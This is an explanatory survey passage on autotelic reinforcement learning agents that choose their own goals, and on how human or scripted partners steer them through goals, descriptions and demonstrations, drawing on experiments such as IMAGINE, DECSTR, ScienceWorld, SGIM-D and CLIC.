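# Human-Proposed Goals and Shared Curricula for Agents That Set Their Own Goals

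## Agents that set their own goals, and how people can add to them

An autotelic agent is a learning program that generates, selects and practises its own goals. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, or goal). Most such agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more of it. An engineer usually writes the reward for one particular task, but an autotelic agent has no such task. It picks something to achieve, checks for itself whether it succeeded, and builds up a range of skills over many attempts. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to developmental robotics, which models how children learn, and describes how that field merged with reinforcement learning based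 on neural networks.

Much of the early work used small simulated worlds of blocks and mazes. Language models can now write their own goals in ordinary sentences, as *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent with essentially the same loop that the simulated robots use.

A person who wants such an agent to learn particular things can give it goals. It is surprisingly hard to tell how much a few of these goals change what the agent learns, compared with what it would have practised anyway. This is partly because the "person" in the experiments is usually a scripted program, and sometimes a language model. Whoever or whatever supplies the goals is called the social partner.

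### The training loop

*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called GANGSTR that controls a simulated robot arm in front of five blocks. The agent sets the velocity of the gripper and the opening of its fingers. Besides positions, it receives 30 yes-or-no facts about the scene, three for each of the ten pairs of blocks: whether the two are close together, whether the first is above the second, and whether the second is above the first. A goal is one setting of all 30 facts, for instance "red on blue, everything else apart". Of about a billion such settings, roughly 70,000 are physically possible.

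Colas and colleagues write a goal as a pair g = (z, R), where the code z identifies the goal (here, the 30 bits) and the function R scores how well a situation meets it (here, whether all the bits match). The agent learns a single goal-conditioned policy for all goals, a function that takes the current situation and z and returns the next movement. Because every goal uses the same neural network, what the agent learns about grasping while practising one arrangement carries over to others.

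A round of training goes like this:

1. The goal sampler, the rule for choosing what to practise next, picks a goal from the goal repertoire, the set of goals the agent can currently represent and choose. At the very start the repertoire is empty, so the arm moves at random and whatever arrangements result become its first goals.
2. The arm attempts the goal for a fixed number of steps, and the program stores each movement and its result in memory.
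3. The program goes back over stored attempts and relabels some of them with goals that they did in fact achieve.
4. It computes the rewards and updates the policy, on the original and the relabelled attempts alike.
5. Any arrangement the arm has produced for the first time joins the repertoire, and a sampler that tracks performance revises its estimates.

Step 3 is hindsight relabelling, and the other steps would hardly work without it. Almost every early attempt fails, and a reward that only marks success gives the policy nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the remedy with a hockey shot that misses to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Similarly, if the arm aims for red on blue and leaves red beside blue, the program can record the attempt as a success at "red beside blue".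 The relabelled attempt is still valid training data because the goal affects which movements the arm makes but not the physics. The learning algorithm does have to be able to use movements made for another purpose. In a toy test, the agent had to flip bits one at a time until a string matched a target, with no signal of partial success. A standard learner solved strings of up to 13 bits, and the same learner with relabelling solved strings of up to 50.

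The sampler in step 1 can pick goals at random, but many agents instead favour goals with high learning progress, the recent change in success. Gaven and colleagues write it as P_t(g) − P_{t−k}(g), where P_t(g) is the agent's chance of achieving goal g after t training episodes. This past change is a proxy for the improvement still to come. Samplers commonly take its absolute value so that the agent also practises goals it has begun to forget.

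Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, used a version of this for DECSTR, an earlier agent with three blocks. DECSTR grouped goals by date of discovery and sampled group i with probability proportional to (1 − C_i) × |LP_i|, where C_i is the recent success rate and LP_i the learning progress. Suppose one group has 90% success and a recent gain of 10 points, and another has 30% success and a gain of 20. Their weights are 0.01 and 0.14, so the agent samples the second group fourteen times as often. A group on which the arm always fails shows no progress, so its weight is zero.

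These estimates are hard to make when there are many goals. Testing every goal regularly is accurate but takes a lot of computation, and updating a goal's estimate only after the agent practices that goal misses any improvement from practicing similar ones. Gaven and colleagues trained a language model to predict its own success from the wording of a goal, so that estimates for related goals change together.

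### Why the agent stays near what it has already reached

Every part of this loop depends on what has already happened. The repertoire holds arrangements that have occurred at least once, relabelling substitutes outcomes that occurred, and measuring learning progress requires a record of attempts. In the five-block experiment, the blocks start each episode scattered on the table, never stacked. The agent could first build a tower of five only through a long run of lucky placements, and until then it cannot set the tower as a goal or practise it. Colas and colleagues argue more generally that agents that build their goals from past experience sample only within the region that experience spans, which "drastically limits exploration".

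The boundary does move, because an arm that practises stacks of two will occasionally drop a third block on top. On its own, the five-block agent found some fairly elaborate arrangements, such as two separate stacks of two, or a small pyramid next to a stack of two, but it never found stacks of four or five. It also could not learn to reproduce the elaborate arrangements it found, and it is not clear that a longer search would fix this.

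Akakzia and colleagues used the five-block arm to test two cleverer ways of choosing among known goals. The first sampler used learning progress to choose among eleven hand-made groups of goals. It did better than random choice, but the agent never mastered the full range. The second favoured goals whose difficulty the agent was unsure about, and did no better than random. They explain that a goal on which the agent is improving, or about which it is uncertain, need not be a stepping stone to anything new. That seems right, though it rests on five training runs per method in one environment.

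The three-block agent mastered all 35 arrangements that its world allows, but it had help. After an initial period of free exploration, a scripted partner began some episodes with blocks already stacked (two high in 21% of them, three high in 9%) and put a block in the gripper half the time. The agent's performance fell significantly when Akakzia and colleagues removed this help. In the original relabelling experiments, the researchers themselves helped. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not at first train their robot arm to lift a box to a point in the air, so they recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the episodes from there. They later found that the arm could learn without this if some of the target positions were on the table. In both versions, a very small choice by the researchers determined whether the arm learned to lift the box.

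### Where people can step in

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, observe that teaching can change how an agent represents its goals or how it samples them. Such teaching includes several different activities.

A person can describe what has just happened ("you put red on blue"), and the agent can later use that sentence as a goal. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built an agent called IMAGINE that uses such sentences, which were supplied by a scripted partner. A person can also demonstrate a task, such as building a tower. The agent can then copy the movements or take the finished tower as a goal and reach it in its own way.

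More directly, a person can propose a goal and have the agent attempt it immediately. Training episodes of this kind are called social, and all others are self-directed. A good proposal is a little beyond what the agent can manage alone, in what psychologists call the zone of proximal development.

Giving a hint requires less of a person than specifying a goal. They might only say which of two outcomes looks more promising, which biases the agent's exploration toward that outcome. A person can also choose the order and difficulty of the tasks. If the agent shares in that choice, the curriculum is called mixed-initiative.

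### Measuring how far people steer the agent

"Steering" can mean several things, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the others. Three measures keep them apart.

The simplest measure is the agent's average success rate across the goals its human partner supplied, when it attempts each one alone after training.

Coverage is the share of the goals a person cares about that the agent can reach reliably, say in at least 80% of attempts. People usually care about more goals than they mention. Someone who proposes a tower in one order of colours, for example, probably wants towers in general. Akakzia and colleagues come close to measuring coverage. They defined eleven classes of arrangements, chosen because people can easily describe them, drew 24 arrangements from each and averaged the success rates by class. An agent that half-masters every goal gets the same overall average as one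 that fully masters half of them, so the results for the separate classes matter more than the overall average. The experimenter also decides which goals belong in the set, and Colas and colleagues warn that such tests reflect the experimenter's own view of which goals are relevant.

Comparing two agents with the same amount of training, one with human goals and one without, shows how human goals change the distribution of achieved goals. Let p(g) be the share of episodes that end in arrangement g for the agent with human goals, and p₀(g) the share for the agent without. A simple summary is D = ½ Σ |p(g) − p₀(g)|, which is 0 if the two agents reach each arrangement equally often and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Both shares should count only self-directed episodes, since otherwise the partner's requests produce part of the difference. The IMAGINE experiments include a related measure,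 a count of "interesting" interactions over the latest 600 episodes, whether or not the agent was aiming at them.

Suppose a person proposes one tower of four blocks. The trained arm might build it nine times in ten on request, but fail at every other tower and go back to pushing blocks around when nobody asks for anything. Success on the human goal is then 90%, but coverage is poor and D is near zero.

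These numbers also depend on the agent's design. The five-block agent's neural network treats the blocks as interchangeable, so practice on one tower of five can also help with the other 119 orders of the same blocks. Some of the progress that seems to come from a single human goal is therefore due to the engineers' choice of network.

### The argument for teachable agents

Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent that decided everything alone, with no regard for anyone's needs, "would be useless, perhaps even dangerous", while one that needed instruction at every step would not be autonomous, and few people would call it intelligent. They propose a weaker kind of autonomy, in which the agent sets its own goals and learns from its own signals, but people can influence which goals it takes up. They call this a teachable autotelic agent.

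They draw support from education research, which distinguishes direct instruction, free play, and guided play, in which a tutor steps into the child's own exploration. They cite work that finds guided play the most efficient of the three, and argue that AI research had no real counterpart to it. They present IMAGINE and the two block-stacking agents as first steps. All of these agents learned from programs that acted as tutors, so the comparison with children has so far supplied ideas but has barely been tested.

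An agent can choose all its own goals during training and still follow instructions afterwards, which weakens the first half of the dilemma. After the three-block agent had practised, a scripted partner described the changes it made to the scene, producing 5,000 examples in a simplified language. The agent then carried out 89% of instructions on the first try and 99% within five tries. Nobody had told it what to practise, although the program that set up its table had helped.

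This works if the agent's repertoire contains what people later ask for. It will when there are 35 possible arrangements, but with 70,000, an agent that practises alone never discovers the tall towers, so it can't build them when asked. The case for adding human goals *during* training therefore seems to rest mostly on reaching skills the agent would miss on its own, and less on a general conflict between autonomy and usefulness.

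Another good reason to leave people out is the amount of practice these agents need. The three-block agent took about 1.24 million episodes to reach 95% success on 35 arrangements of its blocks. If a person gave each episode ten seconds of attention, that would take about 3,400 hours, or 86 forty-hour weeks. A variant that aimed at exact block positions learned faster, in 708,000 episodes, but that would still take 49 weeks. Sigaud and colleagues agree that always monitoring an agent's progress and thinking up new tasks for it is "too much load for the tutor". In the IMAGINE experiments, the scripted partner was by default present at every episode and supplied every valid description of what had happened, which a program can do easily but a person could not.

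But this is an argument only against supervising every episode, which a partner doesn't need to do. The important quantity is the external share, q, the fraction of training episodes whose goal comes from outside the agent. At q = 0.001, about 1,240 of those 1.24 million episodes would have a human goal. At ten seconds each, a person would need roughly three and a half hours to supply them, which is practical if so few goals make a difference.

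## Describing outcomes in words so that they become goals

Describing outcomes is probably the least demanding way for a person to help such an agent. The person doesn't have to know what the agent can do or plan a lesson, only watch an attempt and say what happened. But the agent can only practise "grasp red door" if it can tell when it has grasped a red door, so it has to learn what the description means.

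In *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019), an agent walks around a room in a 3D video game, following instructions such as "Go to the armor". If it reaches the blue torch instead, a teacher program that can read the game's internal state supplies the sentence "Go to the blue torch", and the attempt is stored as a success at that instruction. This is hindsight relabelling with sentences in place of positions, and a small amount of it was enough for good performance. The agent did not choose its own goals, because the instructions came from outside. In *IMAGINE*, Colas and colleagues kept the descriptions but had the agent use them to set its own goals and score its own attempts.

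### How IMAGINE turns a sentence into a goal

The IMAGINE agent moves around a flat square called Playground, which holds three objects at a time. The objects come from a list of 32 (ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, food and water), and each is red, green or blue. The agent can go to a part of the square, grasp an object, or make an animal or plant grow by bringing it water or, for animals only, food. A small grammar generates 256 achievable goals, such as "grasp red cat" and "grow any animal". The social partner is a scripted program that includes only 192 of these goals. Colas and colleagues held back the other 64 for testing.

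An episode works as follows:

1. The agent picks a sentence from its repertoire at random. At the very start it has no sentences, so it feeds random numbers to the policy in place of a goal.
2. The partner lays out a scene in which the goal is possible. For "grow blue lion" it adds a blue lion and some food or water, and it fills any remaining place with a random object.
3. The agent acts. At the end, the partner lists every sentence it knows that is true of the final scene. If the agent is holding a red door, the list includes "you grasp red door", "you grasp any door", "you grasp red furniture", "you grasp any furniture" and "you grasp any red thing".
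4. The program deletes the word "you" from each sentence and adds the rest to the repertoire.
5. It stores the final scene together with each of these sentences as a positive example. Every other sentence in the repertoire becomes a negative example for the same scene.
6. The policy trains on stored movements. For each movement, the program scans 40 candidate goals and favours those that the scene satisfies.

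Step 6 depends on a learned reward function, which the program retrains on the stored examples every 1,200 episodes. The function R(s, g) takes a scene s and a sentence g and returns 1 if the sentence is true of the scene, and 0 otherwise. A language network turns the sentence into a list of 100 numbers. From these it computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every feature of an object, such as its type, its colour and how much its size has changed since the episode began. A second network, f, then scores the objects one at a time:

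R(s, g) = 1 if f(s_i ⊙ α(g)) > 0.5 for at least one object i, and 0 otherwise.

Here s_i contains the features of object i and of the agent's body, α(g) contains the weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Since f is the same for every object, whatever it learns about grasping from cats also applies to doors. Colas and colleagues compared this object-by-object version with a network that processed the whole scene at once. They used the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On sentences the partner had used as descriptions, the object-by-object version scored 0.98 and the whole-scene network scored 0.60, which was too low to train a policy.

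Once R is accurate, the agent can score an attempt without the partner, even when the goal is a sentence the partner has never used.

### Recombining known sentences

That last ability lets the agent invent goals. The program finds pairs of known sentences that differ in exactly one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", and treats the differing words as interchangeable. It then substitutes them in other sentences, so "grasp green tree" yields "grow green tree". This goal is new because the partner never mentions growing plants.

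The procedure produces 136 new sentences when applied to all 192 described goals. Of these, 56 are among the 64 test goals. The other 80 are ungrammatical ("go bottom top") or impossible in Playground ("grow red lamp"). The eight test goals it misses all contain "flower", a word the partner never uses, so no substitution can produce it.

Colas and colleagues trained ten agents with recombination and ten without. Both groups reached 95% success on the described goals. On the 64 test goals, the agents with recombination succeeded 76% of the time and those without it 51%. Growing a plant or "living thing" accounts for 48 of the 64 test goals, so the overall figure mostly reflects one skill.

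The agent's behaviour with plants shows how the improvement happened. Before it invented any goals, an agent told to grow a plant brought food and water equally often, as it would for an animal. The reward function was already better than the policy, because it checked whether the plant had grown, which only water could cause. So when the agent began to practise goals such as "grow green tree", which reused the partner's words "grow" and "tree", it gradually learned by itself to bring water instead of food.

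The agents with recombination also tried more things. They more often brought supplies to both plants and furniture. Colas and colleagues count watering a lamp as interesting exploration, since a child might do something similar, though this behavior might be unwanted in a gardening robot.

Removing half of the invented goals at random still left a significant improvement on the test goals. The agents did about as well on plant goals that had been removed as on those they had practised, so the skill carried over between similar sentences. Adding meaningless sentences was more harmful, and when these strings of random words made up a larger part of the invented goals, the improvement over agents without recombination was no longer significant. The benefit also depended on the policy network. With one that processed the whole scene at once, success on the test goals was 15% with recombination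 and 17% without. An agent gains from an invented goal only if its networks can already interpret the sentence reasonably well.

IMAGINE also wastes practice on goals that the agent can't achieve. The sampler draws from the described and the invented goals with equal probability, so once it has all 136 invented goals, about 29% of episodes go to impossible ones. A sampler based on learning progress might avoid most of these. Gaven and colleagues tested theirs in a text version of Playground with 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible. Their agent reached at least 90% success in every category of possible goal, while one that sampled goals uniformly did not. In that experiment, the environment reported success and no partner described anything, so it is not clear how well this would work when the agent is still learning its reward function.

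### A partner who is often absent

By default, IMAGINE's partner comments on every episode and leaves nothing out. Colas and colleagues also tried less attentive partners, with five agents for each variant. All of these agents recombined sentences, and the researchers compared them with an agent that didn't recombine sentences but had a fully attentive partner.

When the partner was present in a random 10% of episodes, the agents matched that standard on the test goals. When it was present only for the first 10% of episodes, they did significantly better. This is probably because the partner gets through its whole list early. The agents discover all 192 described goals within the first few thousand episodes, and after that they mainly need an accurate reward function, which they get sooner when the descriptions come early.

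A full run lasted about 96,000 episodes, so the first tenth is about 9,600. A person who spent ten seconds commenting on each would need about 27 hours, which is a lot of work but possible. But ten seconds is hardly enough to recite every true sentence, and in step 5 above the program treats any known sentence that the partner leaves out as false. A person who said only "you grasped the red door" would teach the agent that it had not grasped any furniture.

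In another variant, closer to how people talk, the partner gave one true sentence and one false one per episode, labeled as such, in either every episode or half of them. Both versions matched the baseline. But even the half-time version would take a person about 133 hours, so a thorough partner who leaves early seems to be the better choice. All of these partners were programs that never made a mistake, and Colas and colleagues leave unreliable feedback to future work.

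### Choosing what to mention

Even an exhaustive partner in Playground is quite selective, because someone has already chosen which 192 sentences are worth saying. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, examined what happens without such a list. They used ScienceWorld, a simulated household where observations and actions are both text, and restricted the agent to the kitchen. There the agent has about 800 valid actions at each step and can, for example, fill a cup at the sink and heat it on the stove.

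A goal here is a piece of text, such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieves it when those exact words appear in the description of the room. The partner is a program that searches for matching text. It cares about 14 goals that lead up to freezing and boiling water. Teodorescu and colleagues call a goal hard if the agent has to obtain water first. They trained ten agents of each kind for 800,000 steps, in episodes of 30 steps, and scored them out of 100 on the partner's goals:

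| Agent | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Partner names any of the 14 goals that occur | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Agent receives the 14 goals, but no descriptions | 4.2 | 0 |
| Partner names everything that occurs (stopped at 400,000 steps) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner names the 14 goals, but rare ones get little replay | 50.3 | 17.2 |
| Agent receives the 14 goals and 100 nonsense goals, with descriptions | 67.7 | 42.0 |
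| Partner names the 14 goals; agent favours goals of middling difficulty and explores onward from them | 87.3 | 76.4 |

The talkative partner did so badly because almost any action in the kitchen changes some description. Moving a cup into a bowl creates a new goal, and moving the bowl into the fridge creates another. The agent accumulated about 50,000 goals and chose uniformly which to replay from memory, so the 14 that the partner cared about would have made up about 3 in every 10,000 choices. The score of zero covers only those 14 goals, so it is weak evidence of what else the agent could do. It does show that a person who wants the agent to learn particular skills should describe only a small part of what happens.

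The agent without descriptions learned almost nothing, even though it knew from the start exactly what the partner wanted. It received a reward only if it achieved the goal it was aiming at, whereas the other agents also learned from achieving a different goal by accident. It also used a simpler memory, so the missing descriptions may not explain the whole gap. The result for the agent with the nonsense goals makes it more likely that the missing descriptions explain most of the gap. About 88% of that agent's targets were made-up substances, yet its score was not significantly below that of the agent in the first row. Pursuing these targets still led it to do a variety of things, and the partner described the useful ones.

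This seems to conflict with IMAGINE, in which meaningless goals cancelled the benefit of recombination. The difference may be because ScienceWorld checks for exact text, so a nonsense goal never produces a reward, while IMAGINE's reward function is a neural network that can return a false success for a sentence it cannot interpret.

#### Learning goals that rarely occur

Some of the 14 goals almost never come up by chance. When Teodorescu and colleagues let an agent act at random for 800,000 steps, it opened the empty freezer 4,975 times, turned on the empty sink 4,118 times, came across water 473 times, and came across water in a running sink 68 times. It never achieved any of the other goals.

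If the agent replayed its memory in proportion to these counts, water in the sink would make up 0.7% of its practice material. The imbalance would get worse, because an agent that becomes good at opening the freezer stores more examples of opening it. To correct this, the program first picks a goal, with equal probability for each, and then picks a stored attempt, which is a success half the time. With four known goals, water in the sink gets a quarter of the replay, however rarely it has occurred. Removing this correction reduced the score from 71.9 to 50.3 and hurt performance more on the hard goals.

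The agent in the last row of the table did best. It preferred goals on which it succeeded about half the time. When an attempt ended, it often went on to a second goal from where it was, and tried a few random actions. That makes boiling more likely, since the agent sometimes already has water when it begins to experiment. Its results also varied much less from run to run. Most of the other agents' results depended heavily on whether they happened to find the easy goals early.

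### Learning the skills first

In DECSTR, the three-block agent, language is introduced only after the agent can build all 35 arrangements. The scripted partner's descriptions use 102 sentences such as "get red above green". Akakzia and colleagues trained a separate network on these descriptions to generate arrangements that would satisfy a given sentence, starting from the current scene. The agent picks one and builds it with the skills it already has.

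A sentence about two blocks leaves the third one free, so on average 16.7 different arrangements satisfy it. The training examples contained only about a fifth of these, but the network learned to generate at least 90% of them, and at least 93% of what it generated was correct. If one arrangement fails, the agent can try another. The descriptions also take fairly little time to produce. At ten seconds each, a person could describe the 5,000 examples in 14 hours, and the network then trains in a few minutes.

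Akakzia and colleagues compared DECSTR with an agent that, like IMAGINE, learned its skills with sentences as goals. They gave this agent a perfect reward function but no recombination. It carried out 76% of instructions, against DECSTR's 89%, and never stacked anything. But they report training it for only 14,000 episodes, while DECSTR needed over a million to master its arrangements. If the 14,000 figure is right, the comparison is weak evidence about whether skills or language should come first.

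DECSTR's agent practises first and receives the partner's sentences afterwards, too late for them to affect what it practises. Sigaud and colleagues conclude that this order leaves no room for teaching through language while the agent is acquiring its skills. A partner who only wanted towers could say so, but only after the agent had practised all 35 arrangements. During practice, the partner could influence the agent only physically, by stacking blocks at the start of some episodes. Akakzia and colleagues themselves wanted to interleave the two phases in later work so that the partner could teach during practice.

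### Does describing steer the agent?

In one sense it clearly does, because without recombination, every goal that IMAGINE can choose is a sentence its partner has used. The external share q does not reflect this. It is zero because the agent picks the goal of every episode itself.

The partner has little influence over which of these goals the agent chooses, however. Sigaud and colleagues note that the partner guides which goals IMAGINE learns to represent but gives no direct incentive to pursue one over another. Repeating a sentence doesn't change how often the agent picks it, because the sentence is already in the repertoire and the agent samples all described goals with equal probability. A subject's share of the choices depends on how many *different* sentences describe it. Nine of the 192 sentences are about going somewhere, so they get about 5% of the choices among described goals,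 however much the partner cares about them. A person could get the agent to choose what they want more often by describing it in many ways, but this is a clumsy way to express a preference.

A more serious objection is that the partner can only describe outcomes the agent has already reached. This is true, but the partner's choice of which outcomes to describe can indirectly lead the agent to new ones. In ScienceWorld, the random agent never achieved a hard goal in 800,000 steps, while the agent whose partner named 14 outcomes as they occurred scored about 50 on those same goals. Naming water when it appeared caused the agent to fetch it repeatedly, and boiling or freezing it then took only a few more actions. Describing an easy outcome is therefore useful if it leads to harder ones, even when the person has no interest in it for its own sake.

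Recombining words changes more directly which goals the agent can set, and the partner's vocabulary determines which ones. If the partner talks about grasping trees and growing lions, the agent can set the goal "grow tree", even if the partner has never seen that happen. The same sentences also give the agent the goal "grow lamp" once it can grasp lamps, and the partner cannot withdraw that goal. The agent cannot set goals about flowers until someone mentions one. Language models have since loosened this last restriction. Chan and colleagues had already found that a pretrained language network let their agent follow instructions containing words it had never met in training, and a later agent called LMA3 uses a language model to write the descriptions.

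The most direct test of steering would be to train two identical agents with partners who care about and describe different things, such as animals and furniture, then compare what the agents do when left alone. Neither the IMAGINE nor the ScienceWorld experiments included this test. They show that agents become good at what their partners describe and at closely related things, which correspond to the success and coverage measures above. How much the descriptions change the distribution of achieved goals, D, is unknown.

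Even a partner whose descriptions guide the agent well must wait for it to do something worth describing. If a person wants the agent to make ice but it has not yet found water, they can't say anything useful about ice. They can only praise a related step, such as opening the freezer, and hope that it leads to ice. They could avoid the wait by proposing a goal the agent has not yet reached or by showing it how to make ice.

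## Demonstrations as a source of goals

When a person shows an agent how to make ice, the agent sees an outcome to aim for (ice) and the movements that lead to it. It can use either one without the other. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (Nguyen, 2024) calls it emulation when a learner tries to reproduce the outcome by its own means, and mimicry when it copies the movement without trying for the outcome. *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018) gives the example of a tennis coach, who can guide a player's hand through a backhand or ask the player to hit the right corner of the court with any shot.

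Emulation works only if the agent already has enough skill to get near the outcome. A robot arm that has never lifted a block gains little from being shown a finished tower. Mimicry has a different difficulty, which roboticists call the correspondence problem. The learner's body differs from the teacher's, so the learner may be unable to make the same movement, or the movement may have a different result.

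### How SGIM-D uses a demonstration

Nguyen and Oudeyer built an agent that does both, called SGIM-D (Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation by Demonstration). It controls a simulated six-joint arm holding a fishing rod and has to learn to drop the float at any point on the water. Each movement is a list of 25 numbers (four positions for each joint and one duration), and the landing point is two numbers. The line is flexible, so it is hard to calculate where the float will land, and the same movement doesn't always drop it in the same place.

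Training repeats this cycle:

1. The teacher shows one cast, to a part of the water that the robot has explored little.
2. The program finds the 25 numbers that reproduce the teacher's joint movements most closely.
3. It stores the landing point as a possible goal and checks how close the robot can already get to it. This is the emulation part.
4. The robot makes the demonstrated movement five times, with small random changes. This is the mimicry part.
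5. For the next 25 movements, the robot picks its own goals, mostly in regions of the water where its performance has recently changed.
6. If it has landed near the current goal before, it usually blends the movements that came closest and refines the result. Otherwise it usually tries random movements.

The timing comes from *Properties for Efficient Demonstrations to a Socially Guided Intrinsically Motivated Learner* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2012), which tested the agent with several teachers. If the copied movements count as social episodes, the external share q is 5/30, or about 0.17.

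Step 5 uses a form of learning progress. The robot's competence at a goal is minus the distance by which it misses, divided by the distance from the float's starting point to the goal, with a minimum of −1. A region's interest is the absolute difference between the summed competences for the older and newer halves of its last ζ goals, divided by ζ. If five attempts at −0.6 are followed by five at −0.4, the interest is |−3 − (−2)| / 10 = 0.1. If every attempt scores −1, the interest is 0.

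A demonstration can change that by giving the robot a movement that ends in a region it could never reach before. The robot's competence there then begins to rise, and the sampler starts picking goals there without further prompting.

### What the demonstrations added

In the first test, the demonstrations came from the robot itself rather than a person. Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, took 27 reliable casts from the robot's earlier runs, and a program showed one of them every 150 movements, or about 33 times in a run of 5,000. They compared SGIM-D with an agent that chose its own goals by progress but saw no demonstrations, one that only made variations on the demonstrations, and one that moved at random. SGIM-D came closest, on average, to 129 test points spread over the water, but the researchers found that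 it differed from the others mainly in where it explored. The agents without demonstrations ignored one patch of water that only a few unusual movements could reach, while SGIM-D explored it well.

For the larger experiment, the teacher was a person. One of the researchers, who had no experience of fishing, moved a physical arm by hand to steer the simulated one and recorded 127 casts. The robot saw one every 30 movements, or about 167 in a run of 5,000, so it must have seen some of them more than once. Nguyen and Oudeyer then measured how far the float landed from each of 358 test points. From worst to best, the methods were:

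1. Watching the demonstrations without ever moving.
2. Moving at random.
3. Choosing goals by progress without demonstrations, and copying demonstrations all the time, which did about equally well.
4. SGIM-D, whose average error was half that of random movement and close to the noise in the arm itself.

The robot that only watched had very little data and couldn't reproduce the person's movements exactly. The robot that copied constantly is a more informative comparison. It used all 30 movements after each demonstration to try variations of that demonstration, six times as many as SGIM-D, and did worse. So copying a demonstration seems to help for a short period, after which the robot learns more by setting its own goals.

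This evidence comes from only one simulated arm and one teacher, who had helped design the learner. The robot received demonstrations throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show whether their effect would fade after they stopped.

### Narrowing a large space

The fishing robot's designers told it roughly how large the reachable area was. An agent in a more open world wouldn't know this and could waste most of its practice on impossible goals. *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer, 2011) tested this by making the goal space 20 times larger while keeping the arm the same. Without demonstrations, the robot's goals were scattered and it didn't identify which regions were out of reach. With a demonstration every 150 movements, most of its goals fell within the reachable area.

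Nguyen and Oudeyer later made the goal space 10,000 times larger than the reachable area. A robot picking goals there uniformly would, on average, pick a reachable one less than once in 5,000 tries. Measuring progress doesn't help until the robot has made enough attempts in the reachable area to detect any. The robot without demonstrations did worse than it had in the small space, though still better than random movement. SGIM-D kept its precision because each demonstration gave it a goal it could reach.

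This restriction excludes only goals the robot could not have reached anyway, provided the teacher knows the whole reachable area and demonstrates all of it. Nguyen and colleagues note that they assumed such a teacher, and that a less knowledgeable one might bias the robot's exploration.

The demonstrations also narrowed the range of movements the robot tried. In all of the person's casts, each joint turned steadily in one direction, and only the final position changed. The robot's own casts looked disorganised by comparison. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the person's movements came from a random distribution (p = 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰). Nguyen and Oudeyer argue that movements from this "smaller, denser and more structured subset" are easier to generalise from, because a cast halfway between two similar casts will probably land between them.

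This would explain why SGIM-D learned slightly more from the person's casts than from those of other robots. By contrast, a robot that only watched learned more from the other robots' casts, which it could reproduce more exactly. The explanation is plausible, but Nguyen and Oudeyer didn't test it with artificial casts as regular as the person's, so the person's casts might have been better for some other reason.

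### What a poor choice of demonstrations costs

The 2012 experiments with different teachers show how demonstrations can reduce breadth. Nguyen and Oudeyer divided the person's casts into those that landed where the float often lands anyway and those that landed in the harder part of the water. All the robots used SGIM-D:

| Source of demonstrations | Part of the water | Average error |
|---|---|---|
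| Person | All of it | Lowest |
| Person | Hard part only | Similar to the full set |
| Person | Easy part only | Between random movement and self-chosen goals without demonstrations |
| Earlier robots, most reliable casts | All of it | Slightly higher than with the person's full set |
| Earlier robots, casts picked at random | All of it | Higher again, but still better than without demonstrations |

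The robot that saw only easy casts would have done better with no teacher. It explored mostly around the demonstrated area, probably because copying easy casts quickly improved its performance there, which made the sampler choose more goals in the same place. The robot that saw only hard casts lost nothing, since it could find the easy landing points by itself.

Naming an easy outcome helped in ScienceWorld, but the easy outcome there was water, which is needed to make ice, whereas dropping the float close by is not a step towards casting it far away.

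These results also come close to the direct test of steering that was missing from the experiments with descriptions. Two identical agents whose teachers showed them different things explored different parts of the water. But the maps of where the float landed include the copied movements, so some of the difference is just the robot doing what it was shown. The test points covered the whole reachable area, so a person who only cared about the easy part might still have been satisfied.

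### Deciding what is worth imitating

SGIM-D copies every demonstration for the same length of time, regardless of how useful it is. The agent in *CLIC* (Fournier, Colas and colleagues, 2019) can be more selective. It shares an 11-by-11 grid and six objects with a scripted program called Bob. Bob handles the objects to pursue its own goals, which the agent can't see.

Each object has a list of squares that the agent must visit in order, performing an action at each. These steps stand for the stages of using a real object, such as grasping a door handle, turning it and pulling. Whenever Bob changes an object's state, the agent treats his actions up to that point as a demonstration of how to bring about that state, whether or not Bob intended it. This is similar to hindsight relabelling, except that the agent learns from someone else's attempts instead of its own.

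Bob carries out 25 sequences of actions every 5,000 steps. The agent then makes 100 imitation updates to its neural network, each of which trains it to rate Bob's action above the alternatives in the same situation. It chooses an object for each update with probability

p(i) = 0.2 / N + 0.8 × LP(i) / Σ LP,

where N is the number of objects and LP(i) is its absolute learning progress on object i. It uses the same rule to decide which object to practise with by itself. Fournier and colleagues compared it with an agent that chose objects at random, using ten runs of each.

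#### Objects the agent cannot control

In two versions of the grid, some objects respond only to Bob. The agent never makes progress on these, so it chooses them only when it chooses at random. If the agent can control only one of six objects and has begun to improve at it, that object gets about 83 of every 100 imitation updates, and each of the others gets about 3. With random choice, each would get about 17.

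The selective agent learned to control the controllable objects faster than the random agent did, and its advantage was larger with five uncontrollable objects than with three. When all six objects were controllable and equally difficult, being selective made no difference.

The rule cannot distinguish an object the agent will never control from one it has not yet begun to learn, because the agent makes no progress on either. Since the choice is partly random, the agent keeps trying objects of the second kind, but it may be slow to detect that a difficult one is learnable.

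#### Objects the agent has already mastered

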